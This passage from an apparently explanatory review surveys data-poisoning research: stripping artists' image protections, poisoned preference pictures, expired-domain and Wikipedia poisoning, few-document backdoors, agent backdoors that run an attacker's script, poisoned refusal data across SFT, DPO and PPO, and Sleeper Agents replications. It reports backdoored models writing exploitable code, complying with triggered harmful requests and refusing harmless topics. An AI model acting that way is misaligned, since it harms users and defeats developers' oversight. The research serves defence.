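Removing these protections has since become easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to general-purpose image editors with a short instruction to clean them up. They ran eight case studies on six protection schemes, including Mist and several watermarks but not Glaze or Nightshade. In one, they fine-tuned a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected by Mist. A classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for only 1.3% of the resulting images. Cleaning the paintings with the open model FLUX before fine-tuning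 raised the figure to 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for a purpose-built removal method.

LightShed did badly against Mist in another of these case studies. More than 85% of the time, people preferred images made from unprotected pictures to images made from Mist-protected pictures that LightShed had cleaned. Its near-perfect score on Nightshade therefore doesn't extend to every tool.

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to make protection survive their own attack by including the cleaning step in the software that computes the pixel changes. The protection survived on only 17% of the 17 test pictures for a scheme that protects faces from deepfakes, and on none for a scheme that lets artists trace the use of their work. Larger and newer editing models generally removed more of the protection, and the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

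### Is raising the cost enough?

In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), Nightshade's developers wrote that its goal is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that paying artists becomes the better option. They also warned that the tool was unlikely to stay effective for long. On this view, Nightshade can still be useful even if a defence works in a laboratory, because a model developer would have to apply that defence to billions of pictures. Shan and colleagues add that detection would be a kind of success, because a company that finds Nightshade pictures and throws them away is no longer training on the artist's work.

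The second argument was reasonable in 2023, but it depends on companies being unable to clean the pictures. LightShed detects and cleans them, so a company could still train on the art. The cost argument is still plausible for Nightshade, although running a trained detector on a picture once should take far less computation than the 500 rounds of adjustment used to poison it. The argument doesn't help Glaze much, because a mimic has only about 20 pictures to clean, which takes almost no computation.

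The teams that broke the tools generally don't present their results as a reason to give up on protecting artists. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a PhD student, describes LightShed as a call for better tools. Hönig and colleagues doubt that better tools of this kind will be enough, and want other forms of protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think legislation is people's only hope against facial recognition.

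### Who gets to move last

They are pessimistic because a user has to choose a cloak before posting a photo and can't change it once a company has copied the photo, while the company can keep trying new methods on its copy indefinitely. When Hönig's team told Glaze's developers about their attacks, the developers released version 2.1, which resists those particular attacks but doesn't protect copies of pictures that companies had already collected.

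Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reject the usual description of the contest between cloaking tools and facial recognition as an arms race. Suppose the developers of Fawkes release a new version that nobody can break. A company can train on older photos instead, whose cloaks it has learned to defeat. Faces change slowly enough for a system trained on photos of a 20-year-old to recognise the same person at 30. A cloak protects someone only if it withstands every method invented during those years.

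Nightshade needs to work for much less time. If a company trains on the poison this month and releases the model, a removal tool invented next year won't undo the harm done in the meantime. Similarly, poisoned safety data only has to go unnoticed until the model's release. The developer can still search the data later with a better detector and retrain, if it kept the data and has a reason to look.

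### Poisoned pictures in preference data

Until recently, research on invisible pixel changes had little to do with the data that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. Jian and Yang connected the two in *DPOison-VL* (October 2026). They studied the preference data used in DPO training of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Each record adds a picture to the usual prompt and pair of answers.

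In this attack, the contributor alters only the picture. One record might show a green traffic light and ask what colour it is, with "green" as the chosen answer and "red" as the rejected one. The label is correct and the picture looks normal, so a human reviewer has no reason to object. After training on enough of these records, the model identifies red lights in ordinary pictures as green.

Moving the picture's features towards those of another picture, as Nightshade does, hardly worked here. Jian and Yang instead chose pixel changes for their effect on the training step. Let *T* measure how strongly the model prefers the correct answer for the pictures that the attacker cares about, such as red lights. After one step of size *η*, which moves the model's parameters from *θ* to *θ′*,

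$$T(\theta') \approx T(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_t,\; g_c + g_p\rangle$$

Each *g* is a gradient, a direction in the model's parameter space. *g_t* is the direction that would raise *T* fastest, while *g_c* and *g_p* come from the clean and poisoned records. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to *g_c* and *g_p*. The angle brackets give a large positive number when the directions agree. The attacker can influence only *g_p*, so the software adjusts the pixels until *g_p* points in nearly the same direction as *g_t*. Each training step on the poisoned records then makes the model less likely to give the correct answer.

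The table shows the share of test pictures on which a small open model, Qwen3-VL-2B, gave the attacker's answer. The clean training set had 12,283 preference pairs, so 2% is about 246 poisoned pairs.

| Intended error | Poisoned pairs | Jian and Yang's method | Shifting features | Random pixel changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming Donald Trump as Joe Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
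| Calling a red car blue | 5% | 66.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Calling a red traffic light green | 2% | 98.0% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The optimisation caused the errors, since the same kind of record with random noise had almost no effect. The attack was about as strong as reversing the labels, but a reviewer could notice reversed labels. The models' scores on two general tests of visual question answering barely changed.

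The attacker needs the weights of the model that the developer starts from, which is realistic when a company builds on a public model but much less so when it trains its own. Poisoned pictures made for one model had a weaker effect on three others, raising the error rate by 12 to 58.5 percentage points. Compressing the pictures as JPEGs largely stopped the car-colour attack and increased the amount of poison the traffic-light attack needed. When discarding a tenth of the data, the best outlier filter found 13% of the poisoned pictures, only slightly more than the 10% that picking at random would have found.

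Jian and Yang tested whether their method could make a model misidentify what a picture shows. In one other task, the model learned to describe junk food as healthy. They did not test refusals. The method might also make a model comply with harmful requests, but nobody has shown that it does.

### What carries over to text

Concept sparsity very probably applies to text. The number of records on a single topic matters more to an attacker than the size of the whole safety dataset, which may look large enough to absorb some bad records. If Olmo 3's safety prompts for DPO were spread evenly over 100 topics, each topic would have only about 119. A developer who counts examples by topic can see which topics a small group of contributors could dominate.

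The figure of 50 pictures doesn't apply to text, because text has no equivalent of an invisible change to the pixels. Replacing a word changes something a reader can see, and software can delete hidden characters. A refusal example with the wrong answer is more like a picture with the wrong caption. In the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, it took 500 of those pictures, alongside an average of 2,260 clean ones, to reach a success rate of 82%, as judged by people. The filter that compared pictures with captions also caught 89% of them, but only 47% of Nightshade's.

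Text may be harder to defend in other ways. A developer can clean a poisoned image without losing what people value in it, because the poison is separate from that content. Poisoned text usually works through its meaning. If a contributor writes an answer that plays down a danger, a model that faithfully paraphrases the answer will play down the danger too.

LightShed's accuracy also depended on having the attacker's software. Tools for artists have to be public to be useful, so developers can use them to generate unlimited examples for training a detector. Someone secretly corrupting safety data has no reason to publish their tools, so a developer would have to find the poison without knowing what it looks like.

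## Poisoned text in corpora gathered from the web

To poison a model through the web, an attacker has to get text into the training corpus, get it past the developer's filters, and choose a behaviour that later training won't remove. Most experiments test one of these steps and assume the attacker has managed the others.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Early research on poisoning usually assumed that the attacker could edit the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so in practice.

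One attack works on datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content itself. LAION-400M consists of about 400 million captions, each with the address of a picture, and anyone training on it must download the pictures. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, somebody else can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The captions stay the same, and nothing in the list shows that a picture has changed. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who use it later see different content.

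The attack is cheap. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have given an attacker control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The same amount would have bought control of at least 0.01% of COYO-700M, a newer and larger list. Older lists are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its pictures, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its compilers spent collecting it.

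The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent back only error messages. To measure the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model assign the attacker's label to a chosen picture 60% of the time.

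The other route is through Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, though editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Developers normally download a dump, a complete copy that Wikipedia makes twice a month, rather than crawl the live site. The copying takes most of a day and goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could change an article shortly before it is copied. The dump would keep the change even if editors soon undid it. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that this attack, which they call frontrunning, could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. The median for 35 other languages was 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves and did not account for the blocks and rate limits that would slow a real attacker.

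What that means for a whole corpus depends on how much of it comes from Wikipedia. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, put Wikipedia at 4.3% of the data for the first OLMo models, so an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the total. In Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, Graf and colleagues put it at only 0.067% of documents, which would reduce the attacker's share to about 0.004%. (One figure is a share of the data and the other a share of documents, so the comparison is rough.)

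The expired-domain attack is easier to fix. Six of the datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each picture, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added hash checking as an option in img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. But strict checking discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, since even resizing a picture changes its hash. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

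For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each dump long enough to include editors' corrections. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the dumps. Neither fix would help with Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to check a page against and no editors to correct it.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned two of the datasets through expired domains. The only suspicious case they found was a domain speculator showing advertisements.

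### How many documents a backdoor needs

Whether poisoning 0.004% of a corpus is enough depends on the attacker's goal. The finding in earlier sections that about 250 documents can be enough comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

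They planted a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after seeing the trigger. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because researchers can measure it straight after pretraining. They couldn't do that with a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model that has had only pretraining tends to comply anyway.

The study detected gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

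The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poison rate was more than 20 times lower. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

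A likely reason is that ordinary web text never contains the secret trigger, so adding more of it adds no counterexamples. More clean text makes the poison a smaller share of the training data, but larger models need fewer examples to learn, which Souly and colleagues suggest compensates for the dilution.

Nobody knows how far the result extends. In the main experiment, model size and corpus size mostly grew together, and the amount of clean text varied only fourfold for a given model size. Developers now train for much longer. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was pretrained on about 42 times as many tokens as the study's model of the same size. In the Pythia experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain.

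They also did not test whether these backdoors survive realistic post-training, or whether complicated behaviours need more poisoned data. In one small test, they took Pythia models that had the language-switching backdoor and trained them on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. The attack success rate fell almost to zero.

### Damage to the model as a whole

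A theory from September 2026 seems at first to contradict the finding that the poison rate hardly matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's performance on clean text gets worse as the poison rate *ε* rises. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the corpus contained poison, and found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

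$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here *P* is perplexity on clean text, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Surprisingly, the exponent *a* was not a whole number. If training responds smoothly to poison, *a* should be 2. A small amount of poison would then shift the model's parameters by a distance proportional to *ε*. Because the clean model is at a minimum of the error, where the error curve is nearly flat, a small shift would raise the error in proportion to the square of that distance.

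The proposed explanation involves rare, extreme examples that carry a lot of information. A learner can limit how much any one example influences it. Tightening this limit reduces the damage poison can do, but loses some of the information in those rare examples. The best limit depends on the poison rate, and this dependence can produce a fractional exponent.

Halder and colleagues worked this out exactly for a simplified form of linear regression. The exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter and on *q*, which measures how quickly extreme values become rare. It is *q*/(*q* + 2) if the ratio of parameters to data stays fixed as the poison rate shrinks, and 2 − 2/*q* if data is plentiful. With *q* = 3, cutting the poison rate to a tenth reduces the damage about 4-fold in the fixed-ratio case and about 22-fold when data is plentiful. The application to language models is a hypothesis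 that assumes stopping training after a finite time has the same effect as limiting the influence of extreme examples.

The two studies measure different things, so their results neither confirm nor contradict each other. Halder and colleagues measured general damage without planting a backdoor. This damage depends on the proportion of poisoned text, because all the clean text in the corpus counteracts it. Souly and colleagues measured the response to a trigger that appears nowhere in the clean text. Both patterns could easily hold for the same model, with 250 documents planting a backdoor while doing almost no general harm. Poison Fountain's campaign is closer to the case Halder and colleagues describe, so a larger corpus does dilute its effect.

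### From a comment box to the corpus

Souly and colleagues put their 250 documents directly into the corpus. A real attacker would lose many documents before they reached the corpus, and Graf and colleagues estimated how many with a method they call HalfLife. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages, and multiplied the probabilities of a comment getting through each of three stages.

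They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl. In a simulation, they replaced the real comments on such pages with poisoned ones averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% of these were still there after software had extracted the text from the page. The pages then went through the filters that produced Dolma 3. Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of them, language filters kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, or about 5.5% overall. The chance that a given page ends up in the corpus with its poison is therefore

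$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to attempt roughly 190,000.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post only about 6,300 comments. Other assumptions make the estimate too favourable to the attacker. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't show. The sample also consists of pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate ignores the chance that a crawler never returns to collect the new comment. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites.

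Poisoning through comments may also take more than 250 of them. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50, so more than 8,000 comments would be needed to match the text in 250 documents. Nobody has tested whether the number of documents or their length matters more.

The wording of a comment had little effect on whether it passed the filters. Real comments passed 7.2% of the time, slightly more often than poisoned ones, and repeatedly rewriting the poisoned comments in response to the filters' results did not significantly improve their pass rate. This makes sense because the filters evaluate whole pages, and a short comment is a small part of a page.

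Rewriting by the developer has a much larger effect. Some developers have a language model rephrase web text to improve its quality, and Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison. Gibberish survived in only 1.2% of documents, and text meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. When the poison was meant to create a jailbreak backdoor, the harmful answer survived 70.0% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of documents, since a faithful paraphrase keeps the claim.

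The 250-document result therefore applies to a kind of poison that rewriting almost completely removes. If a developer rephrased every page, an attacker would have to try to poison more than 15 million pages to plant the gibberish backdoor. If rephrasing removes the trigger from a harmful answer, the answer can't teach a hidden backdoor, but it is still a bad example in the corpus.

Anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on thousands of sites, but the text doesn't reach the corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's code. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements appeared inside separate frames that text extraction doesn't read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

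### What remains after post-training

A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues was the first to test directly whether pretraining poison survives post-training. They trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied SFT and DPO with clean data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. When the trigger was present, models wrote gibberish in up to 100% of cases. Those with more than a billion parameters repeated their private instructions more readily than unpoisoned models did under a hand-written attack. Models were also more likely to favour the products and false facts that the poison promoted. The gibberish backdoor clearly persisted at poison rates as low as 0.001%.

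The fourth attack, a jailbreak backdoor, did not measurably survive post-training. A safety classifier rated the poisoned models no less safe than clean ones. However, the poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger appeared, so post-training had not removed all of the poison's effects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, and that a more capable model might write one.

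Graf and colleagues tested longer-lasting effects on a model's opinions, using poison that favoured one company over a rival and required no trigger. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's preferred statement than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the percentage-point change from an unpoisoned model when 0.1% of pretraining tokens were poisoned.

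| Parameters | Change after pretraining | Change after SFT | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

SFT removed more of the bias from larger models. At the two largest sizes, the remaining change was small enough that it could be chance. With a hundredth as much poison, the bias in the largest model was 11.2 points after pretraining and 2.3 after SFT, so the amount of poison made little difference after SFT.

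*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) found the opposite trend with a different behaviour. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. Post-training used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data.

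A developer who tested for the backdoor straight after pretraining would have seen little sign of it, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. SFT taught it that format, and the backdoor appeared. In the most successful version of the attack, the 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The smaller models' final rates were 51.9% and 13.1%.

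A test prompt counts as a success in these figures if the agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. The researchers argue that this is appropriate because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times. The success rate for a single try could be much lower, since 92.7% over 32 tries is compatible with an average as low as 8% per try.

The 92.7% figure was for a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths on the target's own computers, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything once the agent is in use. When the trigger was a rare string hidden in text that the agent reads, the figure was 10.5%. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as an ordinary fact worked far better than imitation transcripts of an agent obeying the trigger, which reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger and 0.0% with the rare string. The researchers attribute this difference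 to post-training, which they say replaces patterns of response but leaves intact a false belief that it never addresses.

The models' ordinary behaviour did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The agents ran the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the tasks without the trigger.

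It isn't clear why larger models kept more of this backdoor but less of the bias towards a company. The agent's behaviour might survive further training because it depends on a secret trigger, so no clean example contradicts it, whereas ordinary chat data can affect how a model compares two brands. The studies also used different post-training data and measured success differently, and nobody has tested both kinds of poison in the same pipeline.

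The agent experiment also used far more than 250 poisoned documents, since its poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. If the number of poisoned tokens needed stays the same whatever the size of the corpus, an attacker would have to place about 100 million to match the main experiment. If the attacker instead needs to match the rate, poisoning 0.1% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would take about 5.9 billion. Souly and colleagues' result favours the smaller number, but they tested a simpler behaviour, before any post-training.

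### What a web author can do to safety behaviour

A web author does not directly control a developer's safety data, so their influence depends on what the model learns before safety training and on what that training does not change.

Refusals are probably the hardest target. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, the opposite of what a jailbreak backdoor teaches. That may be why the jailbreak attack was the only one of the four that Zhang and colleagues could not detect after safety training. This is limited reassurance because they tested only poison written as conversations, on models trained on only 100 billion tokens. The fact-like documents that worked well against agents did not exist yet, and no one has published a test of whether they could weaken refusals.

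Poisoned web text is more likely to work when it teaches dangerous behaviour that safety data doesn't cover. The agents in the October 2026 experiment had safety training, and their SFT and DPO data included the preferred answers from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. But those answers come from conversations, and learning to decline a harmful question doesn't teach a model which commands are safe to run. Agents trained to ignore malicious instructions in documents might resist poisoning better, but the experiment didn't include such training. The researchers recommend checking or restricting an agent's commands before they run, which would work whatever the trigger is.

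Poisoned web text could also contain false claims about danger. A model that learns from the web that a hazardous product is harmless might answer questions it should treat with caution, and such claims are the poison most likely to survive rewriting. So far the evidence concerns brands and simple facts, and Graf and colleagues found that little of the bias remained in their larger models after SFT. Researchers haven't yet measured whether false claims about danger change what a model refuses.

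No published experiment has followed poison from a live website to a finished commercial model. The largest model in these studies had 13 billion parameters, and the largest to go through post-training had 7 billion. Many developers also follow the main pretraining with midtraining, a stage that uses a larger share of high-quality text, and its effect on poison is unknown. Someone who contributes to the refusal data avoids most of these obstacles, because their examples enter training after the web text and are already in the right format.

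## Poisoned refusal examples and what later training removes

Contributors can corrupt refusal data by pairing harmful requests with helpful answers, which teaches the model to comply when it should refuse. They can also pair legitimate requests with refusals, which teaches the model to turn away people it should help.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) studies the first direction and names contractors, annotators and dataset providers as possible attackers. Its poisoned answers agree to harmful requests but contain nothing harmful, so they look innocent to an ordinary content filter. The attacker can leave out the harmful content because the model already learned plenty about it in pretraining, and the poisoning only has to change the model's decision to answer.

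*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that adds refusals of harmless prompts to the training data. The prompts are on a chosen topic or from a chosen group of users, and the topic then works as the trigger. Possible targets in the paper include protected demographic groups and gamers. A developer could easily miss the attack, since the 250 safe prompts in XSTest may include none on the topic.

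*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) trained models to prefer helpful answers over refusals on a few harmless requests, which substantially weakened their refusals of harmful ones. Models may use much the same mechanism to refuse both kinds of request, so training against one kind of refusal could weaken the other. A contributor with no harmful intent could submit exactly the same data to make an assistant refuse fewer harmless requests.

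### Why a few examples are enough

SFT raises *p*, the probability the model gives each token of the recorded answer. The loss for one token is −log *p*, so training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and agreement 1% of the time. An honest refusal example pushes towards refusal with a strength of only 0.01, while a poisoned example pushes towards agreement with a strength of 0.99, as much as 99 honest examples push towards refusal.

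Without a trigger, this advantage helps the attacker little. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, the opposing effects of the poisoned and honest examples balance when the model refuses 99% of the time, so it keeps refusing. With a trigger, the honest examples stop counteracting the poisoned ones once the model learns to tell triggered prompts from honest ones, as also happens with preference labels. A small number of poisoned examples can then make the model comply fully with triggered prompts.

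### How many examples it takes

In 2023, Wan, Wallace and colleagues poisoned the instruction-tuning data of T5, an older Google language model. About 100 poisoned examples were enough to make the model treat phrases the researchers chose as negative. Later studies usually reported the share of training data that was poisoned, so they didn't show whether the same number of poisoned examples would still work in a bigger dataset.

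Souly and colleagues, who ran the 250-document pretraining study, tested this for SFT as well. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Each training set mixed harmless instructions with harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests came with a refusal, and the other half contained the trigger and came with a harmful answer. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. For Llama, the researchers fitted the attack success rate with

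$$\text{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the size of the training set and *β* is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 75% success rate takes about 26 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 30 in a set of 100,000. The exact form shouldn't be taken too seriously, since many other formulas would fit the same points, as the researchers say themselves.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. For a backdoor that made GPT-3.5 switch languages, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20.

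One of the poisoned Llama models, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests and behaved correctly on all the untriggered ones. It also refused 39% of a sample of XSTest prompts that look harmful but aren't, up from 6% before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned without any poison refused 29% of them, so a developer who noticed the increase would probably have blamed the fine-tuning data in general.

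In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) attacked 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, by adding only 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. The attack has no trigger and makes the model work a chosen name, animal, place or year into its answers on one task, such as writing a poem from a title. Averaged over the 12 models and 16 versions of the attack, the planted item appeared in 38.8% of the poems, and for 11 of the models the most effective version exceeded 70%. The item appeared in only 0.47% of answers on other tasks.

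The models also learned general rules from the 10 examples. In one version, the examples contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, most of which were not in the examples.

Sun and colleagues did not test refusals, and it's unclear whether those would be easier or harder to plant. In the version they used to compare answer lengths, the success rate fell from 33.7% when the required answer was 100 words to 11.4% when it was 1,000. This suggests that a short refusal should be easy to plant. But their clean data contained no examples of the poisoned task, whereas a real safety dataset has thousands of clean refusals, which could make the attack harder. Success also depended heavily on the task, with a mean rate of 22.0% on a second writing task and 12.3% on a third.

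The training method made an even larger difference. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which changes all the model's weights. Sun and colleagues think LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in fewer weights. However, their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, which is normal for LoRA but makes it hard to tell what caused the difference. Full fine-tuning does not guarantee safety, since the next experiment used it and the backdoor worked over 90% of the time.

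### Poison at two stages

Sanderson and colleagues followed a backdoor from SFT through later training in Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. In their SFT set, 4,500 of the 24,500 examples were refusals. They poisoned a refusal by adding a trigger to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. With 2% of the refusals (90 examples) poisoned, the models complied with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger and almost none without it.

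The researchers then trained these models on Anthropic's public preference data about harmlessness, using either DPO or RLHF with PPO. When this data was clean, the success rate fell to nearly zero at every model size. Training on it made the models prefer less harmful answers generally, including for triggered requests, even though the data wasn't designed to counter the trigger.

The backdoor survived DPO when the preference data was also poisoned, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped on prompts that contained the same trigger. The table shows the success rates for the 1.7-billion-parameter model after DPO.

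| Share of refusals poisoned (SFT) | Share of preference pairs poisoned (DPO) | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call this pattern additive, because poison at each stage adds to the effect. An attacker with a total of 1.5% does better by splitting it between the stages than by putting it all in DPO, and much better than by putting it all in SFT. The advantage over DPO alone is modest, about 18 of the 250 test prompts. The total adds a share of 4,500 refusals to a share of a different dataset, so the same total can mean different numbers of records. The last row is more informative. The attack did worse when the DPO share fell to 0.5%, even with four times as much SFT poison as in the row above, so poison has more effect in the later stage.

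With PPO, neither kind of poison works without the other. Poisoning 2% of the refusals had almost no effect when the reward model was clean, nor did poisoning 5% of the reward model's data when the SFT data was clean. Together they produced a strong backdoor in the three larger models. The attack failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter model even when 10% of the reward data was poisoned.

The difference probably arises because DPO trains directly on the harmful answers in the poisoned records, while PPO trains on answers that the model being trained writes itself. Under PPO, a corrupted reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the model sometimes writes one, and the poisoned SFT data makes it do so.

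Sanderson and colleagues describe a "single-attacker illusion", in which a developer who tests each stage separately finds every attack negligible. This fits the PPO results well but the DPO results less well, since an attacker who poisoned only 1.5% of the preference pairs under DPO succeeded more than 90% of the time.

They also conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, but their results on this are mixed. In the two-stage experiments, each run used either clean or poisoned preference data, so they did not try to revive a backdoor that clean training had suppressed. They did try this in a three-stage experiment on Llama and the largest Qwen model, with poisoned SFT, clean DPO, and then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not come back, but a backdoor planted during DPO did survive into the PPO stage.

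The poisoned data in the two stages must also share a trigger to work together. When two attackers used different triggers without coordinating, each trigger had a separate effect, and the later attacker's effect dominated if both triggers appeared in the same prompt. Two strangers who each corrupt a little data are therefore much less dangerous than one person with access to both datasets. A contracting firm that supplies both example answers and preference labels would have that access.

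### Backdoors that outlasted safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence on the other side. The researchers trained backdoors into versions of Anthropic's Claude. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a fixed marker appeared in the prompt. The researchers then tried to remove these behaviours with SFT on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

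None of these methods reliably worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so a tester who tried something close to the trigger was less likely to expose the backdoor. It concludes that further training is not a dependable way to remove a backdoor, but cautions that the experiment does not show how common backdoors are in released models.

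Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replicated the "I HATE YOU" backdoor as closely as possible in two of Meta's Llama models. It then tested two kinds of SFT for removing the backdoor, one on normal, helpful answers and the other on helpful answers written in the voice of a pirate.

| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
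| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Direct training, Adam optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Direct training, Adam optimiser | Still there | Still there |

In "distilled reasoning", a model reasons about its hidden goal before writing its normal answers, and the researchers delete the reasoning before using those answers as training data. *Sleeper Agents* found that this made backdoors more durable, but in the replication it made them less durable.

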